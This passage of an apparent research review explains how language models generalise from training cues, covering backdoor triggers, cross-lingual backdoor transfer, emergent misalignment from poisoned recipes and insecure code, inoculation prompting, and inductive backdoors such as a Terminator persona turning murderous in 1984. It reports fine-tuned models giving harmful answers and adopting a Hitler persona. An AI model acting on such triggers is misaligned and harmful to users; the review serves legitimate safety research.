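Another base model, Llama 3.2 1B, responded instead to the word "per" at the start of the same citation. Phrases beginning with a lowercase "per" produced the tied answer 90% of the time on average, even when the rest was a random string of rare words, compared with 5% for other phrases. "Per" and "RFC" had always appeared together in training, so the data gave neither model a reason to prefer one to the other, much as red 3s give no reason to prefer shape to colour. The preference must have come from what each model was like before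 that training.

When the cue was longer and made of common English words, the original model learned to respond to a combination of several words. It still responded when Lelle changed the verb or the ending, but not when the capitalization changed, and the response did not carry over to any other category of phrase. How far a cue generalizes therefore depends on both the phrase and the model, so results from one RFC citation don't establish a general rate.

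### Training can change what a word resembles

Transfer by resemblance depends on some values already being similar for the model, but training can also move words closer together or further apart. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined this in RoBERTa, an older language model that developers often adapt into a classifier. They selected Amazon reviews so that every training review with the word "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative. They then looked up each word's nearest neighbours in the model's embedding space.

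Before this training, the neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards, they included "flawed", "disappointing" and "wasted". "Book" started close to "movie" but ended up among words like "perfect" and "remarkable".

To measure the shift, the researchers listed a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after training, and used a second model, trained on unselected reviews, to estimate how positive each neighbour was. The score is the average change,

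(1/K) × Σ |f(neighbour i before) − f(neighbour i after)|,

where K is 100 and f is the probability of "positive", here in per cent. For "movie" the score was 67.4, compared with 0.09 when the training reviews were unselected. For "film" it was 0.03 in both cases.

"Movie" moved to the negative words but its near-synonym "film" did not, which is evidence against the idea that a learned link automatically spreads to similar words. However, the model saw "film" in training. The researchers filtered reviews only by "movie" and "book", so reviews containing "film" could still be positive or negative, and training would have corrected a model that treated "film" as a negative sign. A stricter test would remove every review containing "film" from training and then check whether the word pushes the classifier toward a positive or negative answer.

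The shift is also preventable. When Chew and colleagues added a training penalty for moving a word's representation away from its starting point, the score for "movie" fell from 67.4 to 2.28.

### Cues that keep only their topic or meaning

Some cues carry over to prompts that share almost no words with the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes in which fish dishes contained poisonous ingredients and other dishes were harmless. They then asked it general questions unrelated to recipes. Earlier research had shown that training a model on one narrow kind of harmful answer can make it give harmful answers on many other subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*.

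When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no harmful answers to the ordinary versions of the questions. It answered harmfully 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% of the time when a question about making quick money mentioned the maritime industry. These rates are low, but few recipes mention the maritime industry, so a word-level cue like Lelle's wouldn't produce them. The model had apparently learned a cue closer to the topic.

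Learned cues also carry over from one language to another. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by He and colleagues in which a cue learned in one or two languages also worked in others. In GPT-4o, a cue learned in one language worked in dozens more. If the cue is a word that keeps its spelling, only the text around it is new. But He and colleagues also found transfer for cues defined by a topic, which the model has to recognise from different words in each language. *Char-mander Use mBackdoor! A Study of Cross-lingual Backdoor Attacks in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports transfer across Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan languages and connects it to the embedding space that the languages share. A word and its translation can be close neighbours in such a space, so transfer by resemblance would predict this result.

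### When the training prompt becomes the cue

Developers sometimes create a cue on purpose. Suppose they want a model to answer in French, but their French example answers are all in capitals. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) propose adding an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You write every response in ALL CAPS", and removing the instruction after training. If the method works, the model still answers in French but writes in capitals only when the instruction is present.

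Every training example contains the same instruction, so the instruction is a feature with only one value. The film reviews that never contained the word "film" also had a feature with only one value, and there was no link to learn from it. Here, though, the model already has a way of answering prompts without the instruction. Training changes its behaviour when the instruction is present, but the data doesn't show whether that change should apply to other prompts.

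Even an irrelevant instruction can become a cue in this way. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested fixed statements unrelated to the traits being trained, such as a fact about a planet or a chemical element. In one set-up, the model learned to write playfully and in French. When its training prompts included an irrelevant statement, these traits were partly or fully suppressed in prompts without that statement. In another set-up, where the model learned to write in Spanish and in capitals, irrelevant statements made the traits spread more widely. Each condition had only one training run, so some of this variation may be chance.

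A small linear example shows how such a link could form and spread. Let the model show a trait when a score passes 1.2, and let training raise the score to 2 on every example. The score starts at p, the amount by which the instruction already calls for the trait. Training adds a part that is always active and a part that responds to the instruction's wording. Both are active in every training example, so they grow equally, and each ends up at (2 − p)/2. Now take a new prompt that doesn't ask for the trait but has wording similar to the instruction's, to a degree q between 0 and 1. Its score is

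(2 − p)/2 + q × (2 − p)/2 = (2 − p)(1 + q)/2.

| Prompt at test | Irrelevant instruction (p = 0) | Instruction that calls for the trait (p = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| The training instruction | 2 | 2 |
| Similar wording (q = 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| No instruction (q = 0) | 1 | 0.25 |

With p = 0, the trait disappears without the instruction but comes back under similar wording. With p = 1.5, the model has much less to learn, so similar wording doesn't bring the trait back. The example also suggests why results might differ a lot between training runs, since a small difference in the score can move a prompt across the threshold.

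### New prompts that bring the trait out

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the prompts that can bring out an inoculated trait without asking for it. These are examples from its French-and-capitals set-up.

| What the prompt shares with the instruction | Example |
|---|---|
| Its wording, with a negation | "You do not write every response in ALL CAPS." |
| Its structure | "You write every response in bold." |
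| A keyword | A graphic designer who works with headings in capitals |
| Its subject | "You design social media posts and banner headlines." |

Across three set-ups, all four kinds of prompt brought unwanted traits out after inoculation prompting. The researchers point out that a prompt may have some effect before any training, and propose a correction for it:

strength = [T(prompt) − T(neutral)] − [U(prompt) − U(neutral)],

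where T is how often the trained model shows the trait and U is how often the untrained model does. A prompt about banner headlines might produce some capitals in any model, and the second bracket removes that part.

They also tried a version without an instruction, attaching a separate set of weights that already produced the unwanted trait and removing it after training. In the simplest form of this method, none of the four kinds of prompt brought out the trait more than expected. The spread therefore seems to come from the instruction and not from the example answers alone. However, the instruction about capitals is hard to fit into the linear example, because a model can presumably follow it easily, which should have left little to learn.

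Dubiński and colleagues report rates for individual prompts. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format. The inoculating instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The researchers then asked the models their name in the same format and counted the answers that contained "Hitler".

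| Instruction at test | Models trained with the instruction | Models trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | at most 1% in seven of ten models | 31% |
| The training instruction | nearly 100% | 0% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | from 0% to 90%, depending on the training run | 69% |

The second row is clear evidence of a learned link, because the same instruction had opposite effects in the two groups. The third row is weaker evidence than it looks, because asking for humour more than doubled the rate even in models that had never seen the role-playing instruction. Part of its effect in the other group therefore probably did not come from similar wording. The rates also rose substantially with "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which reuses the instruction's words to ask for the opposite.

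The results reversed with an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have. At test, this instruction brought out the persona 90% of the time. Deleting only "well-known" or only "20th-century" reduced the rate to zero, but some rewordings that kept the meaning still brought the persona out. Similar words had been enough for the role-playing instruction, whereas this one required a similar meaning. In terms of the linear example, the second instruction may have called for the persona more strongly to begin with, leaving less to learn, but the researchers did not test this.

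In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on code with security flaws, using the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model gave harmful answers even when the instruction was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model and one trained on secure code gave no harmful answers under that second instruction, so the instruction alone did not cause them.

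The source of the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under an instruction to do so, then tested it for harmful answers to unrelated questions. When GPT-4.1 had written the wrong answers itself, 11.6% of its answers to the unrelated questions were harmful under the training instruction, and none were under a similar harmless instruction or an opposite one. When another model had written them, the rate under the training instruction was 21.6%. A model already tends to give the answers it wrote itself, so training on them changes it less. The source made little difference for Qwen3-32B with a longer instruction, where the corresponding rates were 15.1% and 16.1%.

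### Narrowing the cue

Standard inoculation prompting provides no training examples without the unwanted trait. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues tested the effect of including some. For each of five pairs of traits, such as French with capitals, they made 5% of the examples show only the wanted trait. These examples had the same inoculating instruction as the rest in one condition, a single neutral prompt in a second, and a mixture of neutral prompts, unrelated statements and negations of the instruction in a third.

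The single neutral prompt modestly reduced the spread of the unwanted trait, and the mixture reduced it further. On average, the mixture helped about as much with kinds of prompt left out of training as with new prompts of the kinds it contained. Neutral colours similarly helped image classifiers with new colours. When the researchers repeated the contrasting examples to fill a quarter of the training data, the spread fell to the level of models never trained on the unwanted trait.

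Training can tie a trait closely to the exact wording of an instruction. In a further test, Dymkiewicz and colleagues included some harmless training examples under rewordings of the instruction. The trait then appeared much less often under new rewordings, but just as often under the exact original. They also tied the trait to a password added to the instruction, with wrong passwords as contrasts. The model distinguished the right password from wrong ones more cleanly when it read the password as a single unit than when the password was a random string of several units. In some set-ups, the password brought out part of the trait even without the instruction, so the model had partly learned to respond to the password alone instead of the combination.

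Riché and Warncke also weakened the link, by replacing the fixed instruction with thousands of rewordings so that no wording was constant across the examples. This restored much of the wanted trait under ordinary prompts, but in most set-ups it brought back the unwanted one too. Varying the wording of the cue therefore teaches the model to ignore the exact phrasing, while varying the prompts outside it teaches the model which prompts don't count as the cue.

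### Does resemblance explain the results?

Resemblance to the training wording explains most of these results if one can choose the kind of resemblance afterwards. Another RFC shares a word with the citation from training, a fishing trip shares a topic with fish recipes, and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters shares most of its vocabulary with one to adopt them. But ISO citations resemble RFC citations in form and purpose, and the learned link hardly carried over to them. Deleting one word from the instruction about 20th-century people left a very similar sentence, yet the persona disappeared. Without a measure of similarity fixed in advance, resemblance can account for any result, because a failure can always be explained by saying the model used some other kind.

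The model's own embeddings could provide such a measure. A researcher could record how close each test prompt is to the training prompt before training, predict which prompts will bring out the trait, and then check. This would allow for differences between models, such as the one that picked out "RFC" and the one that picked out "per". But Chew and colleagues found that training itself moved "movie" away from "film", so distances measured beforehand may mislead. Measuring them after training wouldn't solve the problem, because they would already include the effect they are supposed to predict.

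Something other than resemblance to the cue may cause some of the spread. The request to be funny strengthened the persona in models with no link to role-playing instructions, perhaps because it moved them further from their usual way of answering. A fair test would need control prompts that change the model's manner just as much but have nothing in common with the cue.

These experiments can't show whether the model relies on resemblance or a rule either, because a model that judged similarity by the word "RFC" alone would give the same answers as one that followed a rule. An experiment that could tell them apart would have to use cues whose correct answers vary systematically, such as numbers that stand for successive presidents.

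## Can a language model work out the rule behind its cues and apply it to new ones?

Suppose a model has learned to answer like James Buchanan, the 15th US president, after one code number and like Andrew Johnson, the 17th, after another. It then gets a prompt with the code for the 16th president, which it never saw in training. If the model goes by resemblance, it will answer like Buchanan or Johnson, whose codes are closest. If it has worked out the rule, it will answer like Abraham Lincoln. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

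### Held-out presidents

Each cue is a string of random digits with a president's number always in the same position. The string 57201609, for example, stands for the 16th president. The researchers fine-tuned the model to answer each string as the matching president would, but left some presidents out. They then tested it on strings for those presidents.

Overall similarity between strings helps little here because most of the digits are random. The example also contains 20 and 09, the numbers of James Garfield and William Henry Harrison. To answer like Lincoln without having trained on him, the model has to work out which digits matter and connect the number to the list of presidents. The other pairs in the training data contain evidence for both steps, but how Lincoln would talk has to come from what GPT-4.1 learned before fine-tuning.

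Betley and colleagues call this an *inductive backdoor*, because neither the cue nor the behaviour appears in the fine-tuning data. They trained the model several times with different random seeds. Some runs reached perfect accuracy on the held-out presidents, and others stayed near chance.

The successful runs are good evidence that the model applied a rule to new cues, since a model that relied on the nearest number seen in training would have answered as the wrong president. They also generalized much further than Lelle's classifier, which learned the word "RFC" rather than the general form of a citation. But the model does not find the rule reliably, since it found it in some runs and missed it in others.

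Other research also shows that seeds can affect how well a model generalizes. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares small language models that differ only in the seed used for their original training. After identical fine-tuning on facts about invented people and places, the models had to combine pairs of facts learned separately. Accuracy ranged from 30% to 54% among models with 410 million parameters. These models already differed before fine-tuning. The GPT-4.1 runs all started from the same model, so something in the fine-tuning must have made some succeed and others fail.

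### A sudden rise in accuracy

In the successful runs, accuracy on held-out presidents rose rapidly from chance to perfect during the second epoch, or second pass through the training data. The training loss fell smoothly over the same period and looked much the same in the runs that failed, so a developer could not have used it alone to tell which models had found the rule.

Accuracy rose from 83%, which was chance on this test, to 100%. Chance can be that high when one answer is usually right. For example, a model that always says "no" scores 83% if "no" is the right answer to five questions in six.

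Betley and colleagues compare the jump to *grokking*, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022 in small networks trained on modular arithmetic. *ILDR* (2026) describes the usual pattern. The network gets nearly all its training examples right early on but does poorly on new ones. Much later, sometimes thousands of training steps after the loss has flattened, accuracy on new examples rises sharply. The presidents experiment shows the same sudden rise without a matching change in training loss, but the rise came in the second epoch rather than after a long delay.

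The improvement may look sudden partly because of how researchers measure it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that grokking often looks less striking in plots of loss than in plots of accuracy. Suppose the model's preference for the right president over a wrong one grows steadily from −1 to +1. Its answer becomes right only when the preference passes zero. If the answers for all held-out presidents depend on the same rule, they will change at about the same time, so accuracy will jump even though learning was gradual. Plotting the probability of the right answer would show whether this happened, and whether the failed runs were also slowly improving.

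A jump doesn't show how the model gets its answers, either. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports networks whose training curves looked like grokking on questions that require combining two facts. In one condition, the networks answered correctly without first working out the intermediate fact that links the two. A model could likewise score perfectly on held-out presidents without an internal step that turns 16 into "Lincoln".

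Changes in a model's weights do not reliably indicate a change in its behaviour. Earlier work on emergent misalignment had reported that the fine-tuned weights turn sharply in a new direction when the harmful behaviour appears. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The weights turned sharply during the first stage but not during the second, although the safe advice quickly reversed the model's behaviour. This quick reversal largely disappeared once they gave the safe and risky answers similar lengths.

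Research on how fine-tuning produces such generalization suggests one way a single change could cover every president. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning one layer of Gemma 3 12B often amounted to adding almost the same vector to its activations, whatever the input. The vector pushed the model towards a concept it already had, such as caution. In one task, the model had to make risky choices only when a cue was present. Adding a fixed vector to the activations on every prompt was enough to produce this behaviour, with nearly 100% accuracy on new examples. The researchers suggest the vector changes how strongly the model attends to the cue.

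If fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mainly made it attend to the right two digits, it could rely on its existing knowledge of the presidents for the rest. The same change would then work for both trained and held-out presidents, which would fit the sudden rise in accuracy. This is a conjecture, however. Wang and colleagues also found that models trained to respond to their cue did worse than the original model when asked whether they had such a cue.

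### The Terminator in 1984

In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the goals of the character that Arnold Schwarzenegger plays in the *Terminator* films. He is a machine sent to kill in the first film, which takes place in 1984, and one that protects people in the sequels. The training data contained only the protective goals from *Terminator 2* and later films. But when a prompt gave the year as 1984, which was not in the data, the model adopted murderous goals.

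Neither resemblance to the training examples nor a rule learned from them would predict malevolence in 1984. Every example was benevolent, so the model should have stayed benevolent whichever one 1984 most resembled. The simplest rule that fits the examples is to be protective in every year.

The model must have used what it already knew about the Terminator films. Fine-tuning taught it to behave like the character, and the year determined which version it played. No training example was evidence for malevolence in 1984, and background knowledge supplied both the meaning of that year and a behaviour opposite to the trained one. Background knowledge also supplied the new behaviour in the presidents experiment, but there each training pair was evidence for the rule that led to it.

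*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result without fine-tuning. The researchers put facts from the Terminator dataset into the prompt and compared two years, 1984 and 1995. With 1984, GPT-4.1 gave evil responses about 44% of the time after a single fact, and the rate levelled off at 70–79% with more facts. Llama 3.3 70B reached about 30% with 32 facts. With 1995, when the character is protective, the rate stayed at about 2–8% for both models. The comparison shows that the evil responses depended on the year and not on the facts alone.

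They also used facts about Lincoln, Franklin Roosevelt and Washington, and with 32 facts, 40–60% of responses were president-related. This test shows that a model can pick up a president's manner from a few facts, but it had no number codes, so it doesn't show that a model can find the rule behind a series of cues.

### Was the result foreseeable?

A reader commenting on Betley and colleagues' online summary at first found the inference from general goals to the Terminator oddly specific. After seeing the training examples, the reader found the inference much easier to understand, because anyone who knew the films would recognise such specific goals. On this view, the model did roughly what a film fan would expect once the year was 1984.

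The research team granted in their reply that someone who knew the films well might have predicted the result. But developers don't generally know in advance which background knowledge a model will use. The films also support the opposite prediction. In both *Terminator Genisys* and the fine-tuning data, a protective Terminator says he has been guarding Sarah Connor since 1973. The film, though not the data, also shows him protecting her in 1984. The model could therefore reasonably have stayed protective, and it took the villain's role only some of the time. The team added that if fine-tuning merely made certain words and their near-synonyms more likely, training on "protect" should favour "defend" over "kill".

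The example from *Genisys* is the most convincing part of the reply. Knowing the films narrows the possibilities to two, but they are opposites, and a developer would most need to predict which one it will be.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people make such predictions. Machine-learning researchers looked at 64 fine-tuning datasets and tried to predict a behaviour that each would cause. They were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model. The datasets came from a search for surprising effects, so people might do better on ordinary ones. But a test on which guessing scores 50% has already narrowed the possibilities a great deal, and developers normally don't have that help.

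### Fit and simplicity

Betley and colleagues explain their results by weighing how well a behaviour fits the training data against how simple it is for the model. They apply this explanation to a different experiment, in which they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples that asked for a bird species and answered with a 19th-century name. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century. When asked how many states the US had, for example, it said 38.

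For two possible behaviours A and B and training data D, Bayes' theorem gives

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The first bracket compares how well A and B fit the data. The second compares how plausible they were beforehand, with more complex behaviours counting as less plausible.

Let A be a 19th-century speaker and B the usual modern assistant, and suppose A is 50 times as likely as B to give an old bird name. Over 208 independent examples, the first bracket is 50²⁰⁸, or about 10³⁵³, which would outweigh any reasonable preference for the modern assistant. Now let B be a speaker who uses 19th-century language only when naming birds. This B fits every example as well as A does, so the first bracket is 1 however many bird names the data contain, and only the second bracket can favour one over the other.

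The researchers suggest that GPT-4.1 favours the general 19th-century speaker because its original training data included many such people, and probably nobody who spoke that way only when naming birds. They also cite work by Turner and colleagues on harmful medical advice, in which a model needed larger weights to fit the training data equally well when its misbehaviour was confined to medical advice.

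The same reasoning applies to the other two experiments. A table of the presidents seen in training fits the data as well as a rule that also covers the missing ones. A machine that is protective in every year fits the Terminator data as well as the character from the films does. In each case, the two candidates differ only on values absent from training, so the model's answer for those values depends on which candidate is simpler for it.

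This explanation does not easily account for the failed presidents runs. Each run started from the same model and used training data with the same rule, so both brackets should have favoured the same behaviour every time. An ideal Bayesian learner would not find the rule with one seed and miss it with another. Betley and colleagues say that networks only approximate Bayesian inference, but they do not specify when the approximation will fail.

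This explanation is better at predicting what happens when the data contain counterexamples. A 19th-century speaker would be very unlikely to give ordinary modern answers on other topics, so adding such answers should favour the narrow behaviour. Berczi and colleagues tested a similar prediction with examples in a prompt. Half were facts from Hitler's biography with tags around them, and the rest were ordinary assistant answers without tags. The model took on the persona when the question was tagged and stayed closer to a normal assistant when it wasn't. When the researchers tagged the ordinary answers instead, the effect reversed.

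Berczi and colleagues also put the account in a form that predicts a curve:

log odds of a persona = starting value + effect of fine-tuning + effect of the prompt.

If each fact in the prompt adds a similar amount to the log odds of the persona, the persona's probability should follow an S-shaped curve as facts are added. It did when Llama 3.3 70B was given facts from Hitler's biography, passing 50% at about six facts. But putting up to 90 of the old bird names in a prompt had essentially no effect. The researchers suggest that bird names don't point to a definite character the way biographical facts do. That can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on bird names does change GPT-4.1's persona.

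Betley and colleagues stress that explaining a result afterwards is different from predicting it. Nobody had measured the second bracket for the bird names or the Terminator before training. If GPT-4.1 had stayed protective in 1984, the same account could have explained that too, on the grounds that protecting was the simpler behaviour.

### Measuring what is simple beforehand

The account can make predictions only if we can measure, before fine-tuning, how simple a rule is for a model. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested one possible measure. They began with relations that models had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label. Europe might be labeled "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned models on pairs such as Paris and "crab" without mentioning continents, then asked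 for the label of a held-out place such as Munich.

How well this worked depended on the relation. Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained a linear classifier to read the original answer, such as "Europe", from the model's internal representation of "Paris". The more accurate that classifier was, the better the fine-tuned model did on held-out cases. Across 70 relations, the correlation was 0.87 to 0.92 in each of 11 models. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model could state the original facts, how common the names were in its original training text, and the numbers of answers and training cases.

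So a model can know a fact and still be unable to build on it. Every model learned its training pairs perfectly, so perfect training accuracy was as uninformative here as in the presidents runs. But this task was easier than the presidents task in one respect, because the labels for held-out places had all appeared in training.

There is very little transfer without a relation to build on. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model on pairs of biological terms and their catalogue identifiers, then testing it on 379 terms left out of training. Only 5.8% of these ever got the right identifier. The model had almost no success on the 338 terms whose identifiers it had never produced before fine-tuning, even when researchers sampled many varied answers.

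### Predicting how far a behaviour will spread

Other recent work predicts whether a behaviour learned in one context will appear in new ones. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models, each to show one behaviour, such as mentioning goblins, under one fixed system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message). They measured how much more often the behaviour appeared under that prompt than under others. This gap tended to be larger when the training prompt moved the original model further from its usual state, with a correlation of 0.72 for one original model and 0.59 for another.

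Zhao and colleagues conclude that behaviour spreads when fine-tuning changes a default persona that all contexts share, and an intervention supports this causal link. They first trained a model to respond under a "playful" prompt much as it did with no system prompt. When they then taught it to flatter users under the playful prompt, the gap between that prompt and others was 5.6 points, compared with 26.0 without the first step.

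In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute explanations of emergent misalignment based on personas. They measured how close 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning data in the original model's representations. After training on harmful data, models gave more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 settings. Prompting a model to adopt an evil persona produced no such pattern.

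The figure is somewhat inflated because it averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and comes from the network layer with the best correlation.

With some measurements from a trained model, prediction becomes easier. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and measured how often they did the same on others. The two rates followed

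Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. For example, if α were −0.5 and β were 0.8, a rate of 84% on the training subject would predict about 62% on the new one. Lines fitted to four of the models predicted the fifth quite well for flattery, with a median R² of 0.94, but less well for unsafe answers, at 0.67. The values of α and β also depend on the pair of subjects, so someone has to measure both subjects in other models first.

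Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) had less success predicting effects across 24 traits, such as cooperation and power-seeking, in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They trained models to show one trait and measured the effect on the others. The best predictor was the result of the same training on other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. The correlation was only about 0.35 for forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.32 for forecasts based on how traits correlate in people. Some effects were counterintuitive. For instance, training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

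None of these methods would have helped much in predicting the Terminator result. Distance from the training data and the rate on a training subject both predict how strongly a trained behaviour will appear in a new setting. They could have predicted that the model would be less protective when the year was set to 1984, but not that it would be murderous.

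## What do answers on unseen values reveal about what the model learned?

A model's answers on values absent from its training data help identify the rule it learned, because two rules can agree on every training example and disagree on new values. Anyone with access to the model can test it on such values, even when nobody can predict its answers.

Suppose a developer wants a classifier that tells computer code from ordinary prose. By accident, all the code in the training data has Spanish comments and variable names, and all the prose is in English. The Spanish code is labeled X and the English prose is labeled Y. At least four rules fit this data perfectly, but they give different labels to other passages.

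| Rule | Spanish prose | English code | Portuguese prose | German prose | Japanese prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it Spanish? (X if so) | X | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Is it English? (Y if so) | X | Y | X | X | X |
| Which training language is nearest? | X | Y | X | Y | unclear |
| Is it code or prose? | Y | X | Y | Y | Y |

The swapped test uses Spanish prose and English code. It separates the last rule, which is the intended one, from the three language rules, but it doesn't separate the language rules from each other because they all give the same wrong answers. Testing on prose in new languages does separate them. Portuguese is close to Spanish and German is closer to English, so a classifier that goes by the nearest language labels them differently, while each of the first two rules gives every new language the same label.

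Testing on foreign prose alone can't distinguish the first rule from the last, though, because both label all of it Y. A classifier that only detects Spanish would score 100% without using the difference between code and prose, so the developer also needs to test it on code in the new languages.

| Rule | Portuguese code | German code | Japanese code | Accuracy on new code and prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
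| Is it Spanish? | Y | Y | Y | 50% |
| Is it English? | X | X | X | 50% |
| Which training language is nearest? | X | Y | unclear | 50% |
| Is it code or prose? | X | X | X | 100% |

If each language has equal amounts of code and prose, any rule based only on language is exactly 50% accurate. That accuracy shows that the classifier ignores content, but not which language rule it follows. A language rule can give each new language either label, so three new languages allow 2³ = 8 rules and ten allow 1,024, all with the same accuracy. A developer can tell these rules apart by recording the label given to each passage.

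Once in use, a classifier that learned to detect Spanish would label German and Japanese code as prose, while one that learned to detect English would label every German and Japanese article as code.

The labels still leave some doubt about the cause, because a classifier that defaults to Y whenever the language is unfamiliar gives the same answers as one that detects Spanish. Kang and colleagues' results suggest a way to tell the two apart, since the default they found depends on how common each class was in training. Retraining with far more Spanish code than English prose should change a default of Y to X, but a Spanish detector would still label German as Y. Code is also an imperfect test, because a program with Japanese comments usually still contains English keywords such as "if" and "return".

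### Which feature does a classifier prefer?

In 2026, researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, this way on Spanish code and English prose. When they tested it on Spanish prose and English code, it chose labels by language. They then repeated the experiment with 37 features of text, each with two values, to find out which feature the model uses when two predict the label equally well.

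The features ranged from surface properties, such as capital letters or a particular emoji, to whether a passage contains lies, gives harmful advice or flatters the user. A language model wrote passages with every combination of values, and a second one checked them. The researchers built usable data for 663 of the 666 possible pairs of features. They trained on each pair in both directions (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests.

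They trained classifiers mainly by fine-tuning the whole model to output the right label or by training a *probe*, a linear classifier whose input is the unchanged model's internal activations. They averaged these activations over the passage.

To measure how clearly one feature won, the researchers took the log-odds with which the classifier followed it on the conflicting passages. They then looked for one number per feature, its *strength*, such that

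margin of A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B.

Chess ratings work the same way. Each player has one number, and the difference between two players' numbers gives the expected result. To test the strengths, the researchers left out one pair at a time, recalculated the strengths from the rest, and predicted the winner of the missing pair. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. The contests were also consistent. When A beat B and B beat C, A beat C 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes.

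Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and references to being an AI were among the weakest. This is a problem for training classifiers to catch such behaviour. If the lies in the training data are also more emotional than the true passages, the classifier will probably learn to detect emotion.

In one classifier's training data, lying and emotional tone occurred together. The classifier was then tested on a passage that explained in a flat tone that underground clockwork engines cause the tides. Every sentence in the passage was false, but the classifier gave it the label for unemotional text, with odds of about 270 to 1.

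Lying may be weak partly because a single false claim is enough to make a passage a lie, whereas leetspeak and language affect nearly every word. But this can't be the full explanation, because making every sentence an obvious lie didn't reverse the result. Across all features, exaggerating the losing feature moved the margin by an average of 3.7 units of log-odds with fine-tuning and only 0.22 with probes. These shifts were small compared with clear wins, which were often 10 to 30 units wide with fine-tuning and 5 to 20 with probes. Model size made more difference than exaggeration. When the researchers fine-tuned a model with 27 billion parameters, all the safety-related features got stronger, harmful advice most of all.

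### Why the larger feature wins in a linear probe

The researchers derived this result for probes from a simple model of the activations. In this model, a passage's average activation is a fixed baseline, plus a vector *l* if the passage is Spanish or minus *l* if it is English, plus a vector *c* if it is code or minus *c* if it is prose. The averages for Spanish code and English prose are therefore the baseline plus and minus (*l* + *c*), respectively. A strongly regularised probe points roughly along the line between these two averages, so it scores a passage by the dot product of *l* + *c* with the passage's difference from the baseline, and a positive score means X.

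For Spanish prose, the score is

(*l* + *c*) · (*l* − *c*) = |*l*|² − |*c*|²,

because the two *l* · *c* terms cancel. For English code it is the same number with the opposite sign. The probe therefore follows language if *l* is longer than *c*, and each feature's strength is its squared length. The measurements agreed with this. The strength of a feature in the probes depended closely on how much it changed the average activation. Fine-tuned models fitted the pattern less well, and the two methods' rankings of the features had a correlation of only 0.63.

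The researchers did not apply this formula to new languages, but it extends to them easily. If a new language adds a vector *n*, and the language and content vectors are at right angles, then code in that language scores *l* · *n* + |*c*|² and prose scores *l* · *n* − |*c*|². The numbers below are invented, with |*l*|² = 9 and |*c*|² = 4.

| Language | *l* · *n* | Score for code | Score for prose | Mistakes |
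|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 9 | 13 | 5 | prose labelled X |
| Portuguese | 6 | 10 | 2 | prose labelled X |
| Japanese | −1 | 3 | −5 | none |
| German | −5 | −1 | −9 | code labelled Y |
| English | −9 | −5 | −13 | code labelled Y |

This probe gets everything wrong on the swapped test and everything right in Japanese. Content always shifts its score by 4 in one direction or the other. On Spanish and English text, that shift never changes the label, so the labels alone make it look as if the probe ignores content. When the language is unfamiliar enough, content decides the label. A researcher can detect the effect of content without any Japanese text by recording scores as well as labels. The effect of content is half the difference between the scores for code and prose in the same language, which in Spanish is (13 − 5)/2 = 4. The effect of language is the average of the two scores.

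### Changing which feature wins

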